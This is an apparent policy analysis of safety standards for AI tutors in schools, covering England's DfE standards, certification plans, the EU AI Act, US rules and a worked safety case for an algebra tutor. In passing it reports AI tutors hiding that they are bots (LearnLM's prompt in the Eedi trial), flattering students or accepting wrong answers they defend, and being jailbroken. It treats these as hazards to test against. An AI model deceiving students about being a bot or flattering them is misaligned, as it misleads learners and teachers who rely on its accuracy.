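The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated on 19 January, sets 13 product safety standards for AI in schools and colleges. The first version, *Generative AI* (2025), described outcomes and left suppliers to decide how to reach them. The update is much more specific and adds sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, writes that many of the changes reflect what students asked for in a consultation. The supplier that deals with the school is responsible for meeting the standards, even when only the model developer can make the necessary change.

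An AI tutor's filter should keep out harmful content throughout a conversation, however long. It should handle images, several languages, misspellings and abbreviations, and work just as well when a student logs in to the school account on a phone.

Under the standards, the product should record prompts and replies, and alert a local supervisor when a student seeks harmful content or writes something that suggests a safeguarding problem. The supplier should collect contact details for the school's safeguarding lead during set-up and confirm them before switching the product on. This might have helped in the North Carolina case, where the alert went to a counselor who had left. But a contact confirmed in September can leave in January, and the standards' only provision for this after activation is that the school should be able to update the details easily.

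Suppliers should protect the product against jailbreaking (using messages designed to get around its restrictions) and against unauthorised changes to how it works. They should also test each new version or model before release.

By default, the tutor should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with hints or partial steps, ask the student for input, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Switching to a mode that gives answers more freely should take some effort or need a teacher's approval. The product should report to teachers how often students in each class ask the tutor to do the thinking for them, and how often it complies.

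A human-like persona is acceptable only for short, clearly framed role-play, such as practising a foreign language. Otherwise the tutor should avoid names, avatars and phrases like "I think". It should have default time limits, including hard limits that end the session until a teacher or administrator resets it. A teacher who overrides a limit should record why. The tutor should not flatter students or sound more confident than is justified.

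Several systems described earlier would need changes to meet these standards. AutoTutor spoke through an on-screen character, and the Tokyo students practised with a fox character called Maddox. LearnLM's prompt in the Eedi trial included an instruction to hide that it was a bot. ChatGPT's study mode offered to show the answer before students had tried the problem.

### Which requirements someone can test

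| Requirement | What a tester can do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Only staff can lift a hard time limit | Let the session run out, then try a new tab, another device and a fresh login | Very little |
| Complete logs | Compare a scripted conversation with the log | Very little |
| Confirmed safeguarding contact | Try to activate the product with the field blank, then send a test alert | A routine check that the contact is still right |
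| No human-like persona | Search thousands of replies for names and "I think" | An agreed line between friendly and human-like |
| Filtering throughout a conversation | Make the same harmful request at turns 1, 10 and 30 | A pass mark |
| Resistance to tampering | Run known attacks | A pass mark, and any measure of attacks nobody has tried |
| Full solutions only after a genuine attempt | Run leakage tests with persistent simulated students | A definition of "genuine" |
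| No flattery | Count how often the tutor accepts a wrong answer that the student defends | An acceptable rate |
| No long-term harm to thinking or social development | Almost nothing before release | Studies that follow students for years |

"Genuine attempt" is probably the hardest phrase to turn into a test. If the software counts any entry as an attempt, a student can get the solution to X + 4 = 20 by typing X = 1 and asking for it. Requiring students to type in their working would block those who did it on paper. Two suppliers could choose opposite rules and both claim to comply.

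Without pass marks, suppliers can also benefit from testing less. Suppose one supplier tries 300 harmful requests and its filter stops them all, while another tries 30,000 and its filter misses three. The first can advertise a perfect score, but by the 3/n bound its filter's true failure rate could be as high as 1 percent. By similar reasoning, the second filter's rate is unlikely to exceed 0.03 percent.

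The department seems to know that suppliers need more help interpreting the standards' wording. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites imagined scenarios and product concepts for an online resource that will illustrate the standards. Good examples would settle some disputes about meaning, but a supplier would still have to guess how many failures are acceptable.

Some requirements conflict, especially those on monitoring and privacy. The product should record what students write, check for signs of distress and report on every student's engagement. It should also store as little as possible and tell teachers how personal a student's messages are without directly disclosing their contents. Even without the contents, a report that a student wrote many personal messages at 11.40 p.m. reveals a good deal about that student.

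A supplier could reduce this conflict by showing staff only the data their role requires. A teacher needs to see time spent, attempts made and solutions requested, while only the safeguarding lead needs to open a flagged conversation. The supplier could store ordinary conversations under codes that only the school can match to names. It could then still find the code of every student who received a faulty explanation, without knowing who the students are.

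A hard time limit can also end a session a minute after a student mentions self-harm. The final screen should at least show a crisis number, and the alert should go out whether or not the session has ended. A tester can check both in a few minutes.

### Legal force and who checks compliance

Ministers have described the standards as stronger than they are. In *Schools*, a written parliamentary answer from January, the education minister Olivia Bailey (2026) said that they set out safeguards developers "must meet". But the standards mostly use "should", and they state that meeting them could help suppliers comply with other laws.

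Those other laws do bind suppliers. Data protection law applies to any product that handles students' personal data, and the Equality Act prohibits discrimination. The Online Safety Act covers AI services that search live websites or let users share content with one another, so a mathematics tutor that does neither would probably fall outside it. None of these laws requires a tutor to withhold an answer until the student has tried the problem.

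According to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*, the UK government rejected schools bill amendments that would have set clear standards for classroom technology. It promised only to "consider consulting" on certification for generative AI tools. 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, supported the amendments.

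For now, schools depend mainly on what suppliers say about themselves. Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers, explained in a table how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and technology chief had worked with the Department for Education to develop the standards. Oak National Academy, a publicly funded provider of lesson materials, claims to exceed them in Urquhart's *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*. Both may be right, but a school can't tell from a table whether a tutor still filters properly 30 turns into a conversation.

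Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* can help buyers ask better questions. It gives examples of strong and weak answers for each standard and suggests asking first whether the product generates text freely or is limited to approved material. This is a good question because a school can inspect approved material in advance, as designers could with a rule-based tutor. The company sells an AI tutor called Skye and uses it to illustrate the answers, so schools should put the same questions to its competitors.

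Independent checks exist, but they are few for a market this size. The EDDS Institute has audited ten educational technology platforms for legal compliance, cybersecurity, safeguarding and risk management, which is far more than a supplier's table can establish. In written evidence to Parliament, it warned that schools adopt technology whose safety and accountability are assumed rather than demonstrated.

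### England's AI tutoring programme

In spring 2026, the government invited companies to build AI tutors for students in Years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15). The Department for Education's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* describes tutors for English, mathematics, science and modern foreign languages that could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged students a year. The department planned to choose up to eight companies, test their products in schools under teacher supervision, and make the successful ones available nationally from 2027. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reported the choice of six British companies on 25 June.

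The safety standards are easier to enforce in this programme because the Department for Education made compliance a condition of taking part and can drop a supplier that fails to meet them. A school that buys another tutor has only the protections in its own contract.

Supervised trials are a sensible start, but some students will eventually use the tutors without a teacher in the room to correct a wrong explanation or notice that they are upset. The government presents the programme as an answer to expensive private tutoring, much of which takes place after school. If students are to use the tutors at home, the department should include homework in the trials, with an adult reading the logs the next morning, before making the tutors available nationally.

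The department has also paid for benchmarks. Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026) reports that a consultancy will write national standards for how teachers should use AI and other technology. These apparently won't provide the missing pass marks, because a teacher could follow all of them and still use a tutor that accepts X = 24.

Certification may fill more of the gap. In October, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) reported that a government-funded pilot had found that schools faced a "persistent challenge" in working out which products would meet their needs. On 3 November, the education minister Paul Waugh said that the government was working on a code of practice (*Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister*, Tes, 2026). A week later, the department opened a consultation.

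The Department for Education would run the proposed certification scheme itself and certify products against safety requirements, according to Lucas (2026) in *Ed tech certification scheme*. Companies could join voluntarily at first, but ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few do. The scheme would cover AI tutors as well as products such as record systems and web filters. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that companies would have to design products to minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children. A safety certificate wouldn't show that a tutor teaches well, so schools would still need separate evidence of that.

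A department that promotes AI tutors, selects the companies and then certifies the products would be under pressure to pass a tutor that ministers had already promised to schools. It could reduce that pressure by having outsiders test the products and by publishing the results, including failures.

Many teachers oppose the programme. Kenney, in *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners*, reports a National Education Union survey of members in English state schools, in which 14 percent supported AI tutoring, 49 percent disagreed with the policy and 36 percent had no opinion. Opponents feared that AI tutoring would damage students' relationships with teachers, thought disadvantaged students needed help from people, or suspected the policy was a way to avoid more funding. Yet 76 percent of teachers in the survey used AI in their own work, so their opposition doesn't simply reflect hostility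 to AI. They were judging the policy before its products existed, which makes the survey better evidence about teachers' trust than about the products' safety.

Kenney reported in June that tutors had also asked the government to consult them before the rollout. In September, the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) shared an open letter calling for a pause in AI-mediated tutoring in England.

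The education researcher Ben Williamson makes a more basic objection. *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) summarises Williamson's study of three years of English policy. Williamson argues that the government moved from prototypes to pilots and expects to scale up a standard model of AI tutoring, without treating AI as a contested technology that deserves wider democratic debate. His argument applies even to a tutor that passes every test, because a trial showing that students learned algebra safely doesn't show whether the public wants software to do this part of a teacher's job. The two questions overlap in practice, because a trial isn't much of a test if expansion is the only recommendation allowed to follow it. The department could answer part of the criticism by publishing in advance which results would make it stop.

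### When a tutor is high-risk under EU law

The European Union has written similar requirements into law, but they don't apply yet. Its AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a student learns next. The Act also treats systems as high-risk if they decide admissions, assess what level of education someone should receive or monitor tests for cheating.

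This definition probably excludes a chatbot that explains how to solve X + 4 = 20 and keeps no record of the student. It almost certainly covers a tutor that marks the student's answer, estimates whether the student has mastered equations and chooses the next unit. Many LLM tutors fall between these two cases, since even a hint after a wrong answer depends on some judgement of the student's work.

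The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people. A tutor that assesses each student's strengths and weaknesses over time probably profiles them.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Supplier | Find and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the product's life, test against measures chosen in advance, and consider the effects on under-18s |
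| 14 | Supplier | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| 15 | Supplier | Reach suitable levels of accuracy and security, state the accuracy in the instructions, and resist tampering |
| 26 | School, as the user of the system | Follow the instructions, assign trained staff with the authority to oversee it, monitor it, keep logs, and suspend use if it appears dangerous |

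Article 14 of the Act requires oversight that suits the risk and the setting, but doesn't specify how many conversations one person can supervise. Even with a clear screen and a stop button, a teacher following 30 conversations may miss a message that should have made them press it. A good supplier would measure how many conversations one person can supervise and state the limit in the instructions, which Article 26 would then oblige the school to follow.

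In the EU, the supplier of an educational AI system assesses its own product, prepares the documents and declares that it complies. No outside body has to approve the system before sale. The main difference from England is that national authorities can later demand the documents, order a product off the market and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

Suppliers and schools were due to take on these duties on 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. European regulators therefore face much the same problem as England's, since it is easier to require accuracy than to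 agree on how to measure it and how much is enough.

### American rules

No federal law in the United States requires a supplier to show that an AI tutor is safe or accurate before a school buys it. Federal laws protect student records, restrict the collection of data from children under 13, and require schools that receive certain internet subsidies to block obscene images, but none of these laws requires a tutor's lessons to be correct.

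Members of Congress can question companies, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal did on 21 October when they sent Google nine questions about its AI in schools, its research into harm to children and its safeguards (Keith, 2026, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*). Google's answers might be informative, but a letter does not set a standard for the next product. Companies can also make promises, such as Microsoft's safety and privacy commitments for schools (Keierleber, *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*).

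States and districts make most of the decisions. Ohio required every district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, but such policies mainly govern how people use AI and are not a test of the products. New York has no statewide policy on AI in schools. At a legislative hearing reported in WXXI News' *State lawmakers weigh testimony on use of artificial intelligence in schools* (2026), a lawyer for the state's education department argued that purchasing decisions and accountability both belong at the local level.

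Melinda Person, who leads the state's teachers' union, gave an example of what can happen under local control. A district in Salamanca proposed using a humanoid robot teacher and dropped the plan after the union objected. She said little would prevent another district from trying the same thing tomorrow. Assemblymember Robert Carroll added that parents in wealthy Scarsdale have the influence to protect their children, unlike many parents in Rochester or the South Bronx.

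The case for a state standard is strong because few districts have the staff to test an LLM. A state could run the basic tests once, such as whether a tutor can do algebra, so that 700 districts don't each have to repeat them. Districts would keep local control over which of the approved products best suits their students.

Some groups want a pause instead. EdSource's *California teachers union calls for 3-year pause on AI in K-8 classrooms* reports that the California Federation of Teachers cited a 17 percent fall in mathematics scores among students who had used GPT-4. That figure is for the unrestricted chatbot in the Turkish trial. The version with safeguards did no measurable harm, so the trial supports checking an AI tutor's design before release at least as well as it supports keeping all AI tutors out of classrooms.

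### What a safety case contains

A supplier can pass many separate requirements without anyone judging whether the system as a whole is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

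A safety case has four parts. The claim is what the supplier believes, such as that a tutor rarely teaches false algebra. The evidence is test results, trial data and records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including why the test conversations resemble real ones. The conditions of use are the circumstances in which the claim holds. If a school changes those conditions, perhaps by giving an algebra tutor to eight-year-olds, the safety case no longer covers that use.

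In England, NHS standards already require the manufacturer of health software and the organisation that installs it, such as a hospital, to each write a clinical safety case. The same division would suit AI tutors, because the supplier knows how the filter performed in tests and the school knows who reads alerts and when.

A safety case can also merely confirm what everyone already believes. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed dangers they should have caught, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe. A supplier with thousands of satisfied customers could likewise assume that its AI tutor is safe. The best protection is a reviewer who gains nothing from approval and whose job is to look for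 reasons to reject the case.

### A safety case for an algebra tutor

Suppose a supplier wants to offer an algebra tutor to 10,000 students aged 14. The supplier's main claim is that the tutor is unlikely to cause serious harm and that students who use it learn at least as much algebra as those who practise without it.

The conditions of use are narrow. Students type to the tutor through a school account, for at most 30 minutes at a time, between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on school days. Two named members of staff receive distress alerts during those hours. The tutor can't send messages, open records or enter marks. The case covers one version of the model and prompt, and a new version needs a new review.

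| Hazard | Evidence before release | Weakest link | Finding that stops release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor teaches false algebra | Teachers read 3,000 test conversations, many with students who defend wrong answers; software checks the equations | Word problems, where the software has no equation to check | More than three conversations with an uncorrected error |
| The tutor does the student's work | 500 conversations with persistent simulated students; a supervised trial with a later exam without AI | Real students may find excuses that the simulated ones didn't try | The tutor gives the answer too early in more than 5 percent of conversations, or the trial can't rule out a substantial loss of learning |
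| A student in distress gets no help | 300 crisis conversations written with clinicians; drills that follow each alert to an adult | Real students may express distress in ways that nobody wrote down | More than three missed conversations, or any drill in which no adult responds within 15 minutes |

Teachers would need about 170 hours to read the 3,000 conversations, assuming 20 replies per conversation and ten seconds per reply. If they found three errors, the supplier could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.26 percent of similar conversations contained one. With 10,000 sessions a week, up to 26 students a week might still learn something false. If students reported errors as rarely as in Li's experiment, the supplier would learn of about four of these cases. The supplier should therefore keep reading a random sample of conversations after release, even if the tutor passes.

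The trial for the second hazard has to be fairly large. Suppose the supplier wants to rule out a loss of 0.2 standard deviations on the exam, which would take an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. If the tutor makes no difference, a trial needs about 400 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out that loss. It would need more if the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students. Few products have evidence of this quality. Education Week's *We Need Research on AI in Schools. The Feds Should Fund It* (2026) reports that the SCALE Initiative found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers on AI in schools.

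The case is weakest on the third hazard. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, the trial's 400 students, each using the tutor weekly for six weeks, would produce only two or three such conversations, too few to measure how well the alerts work. The evidence therefore rests mostly on the 300 written conversations. A perfect result on those would put the miss rate for similar messages below 1 percent. But if real students were vaguer and the classifier missed 20 percent of their crises, it would miss two of the ten expected each week after release, and staff might never find out.

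The supplier can't remove this uncertainty, but it can avoid relying on the classifier alone by putting a visible "get help" button on every screen and telling students when an adult will see what they write. It can claim that the tutor usually alerts staff to an explicit disclosure, but it shouldn't claim that the tutor will detect when a student is struggling, because it has no evidence for that.

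The case also requires all three parts to be true at once. If a reviewer is 90 percent confident in each part and the parts are independent, confidence in all three is only 73 percent (0.9³). A supplier that reports each result separately can therefore make the product look safer than the whole case supports.

### Whether heavy assurance backfires

Assurance costs much the same for a small product as for a large one. If assurance for the algebra tutor cost £300,000 (an invented figure), the supplier would have to recover £30 from each of its 10,000 students. A company with 450,000 students would need only 67 pence from each. Strict rules could therefore drive out small suppliers, including some that understand schools better than a large technology company does. Schools would then have less choice and less power to demand changes.

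Governments can share some of these costs. A public body could commission the crisis conversations and algebra tests once and let every supplier use them, keeping some items secret so that nobody can train a model to pass. The Department for Education (2026) is spending £23 million on testing AI tools and assistive technology in more than 1,000 schools and colleges. The EU's AI Act lets small companies submit simpler technical documents. Regulators can also ask for less evidence at first, since a supervised trial with 50 students needs less proof than a national release.

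They shouldn't exempt a large company because of its reputation, though. OpenAI has far more money for testing than any school supplier, and Common Sense Media still rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk.

The other worry is that students won't wait for a tutor to be approved. Education Week cites two national surveys in which most American teenagers already used AI for schoolwork, whether or not their schools allowed it. If a regulator holds back a tutor for a year, students may instead use a general chatbot that gives answers freely and alerts nobody at school. Even closing the algebra tutor at 6 p.m., a sensible condition, sends students with evening homework elsewhere.

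This is a good reason to compare a tutor with what students would otherwise use, as well as with an ideal teacher. But it doesn't justify releasing a tutor that fails its own stop conditions. Students can close a chatbot at home, but a school may require them to use its tutor for homework, and parents will reasonably assume that somebody has checked the tutor. A school tutor also wouldn't necessarily replace the chatbot, since many students would use both.

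School tutors face stricter checks than general chatbots partly because the rules depend on a product's stated purpose. England's standards cover AI made available for education, and the EU's high-risk rules cover systems intended to evaluate learning. A general chatbot on a student's own phone can fall outside both, even if the student uses it only for homework. Lawmakers could narrow the gap by requiring protections for minors in general chatbots, which would help students more than weakening the checks on school tutors.

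Regulators should also match the evidence they require to what a product can do. Casap argues in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* that blanket bans could deprive children of early help with reading, and he defends New Mexico's use of Amira's AI screening software. If a screener only listens to a child read and scores the result, its supplier should have to show that it scores children with different accents fairly, because a wrong score could send a good reader to remedial lessons or leave a struggling one without help. The supplier shouldn't have to run 500 conversations to check whether the screener flatters children or writes essays, since it can't do either.
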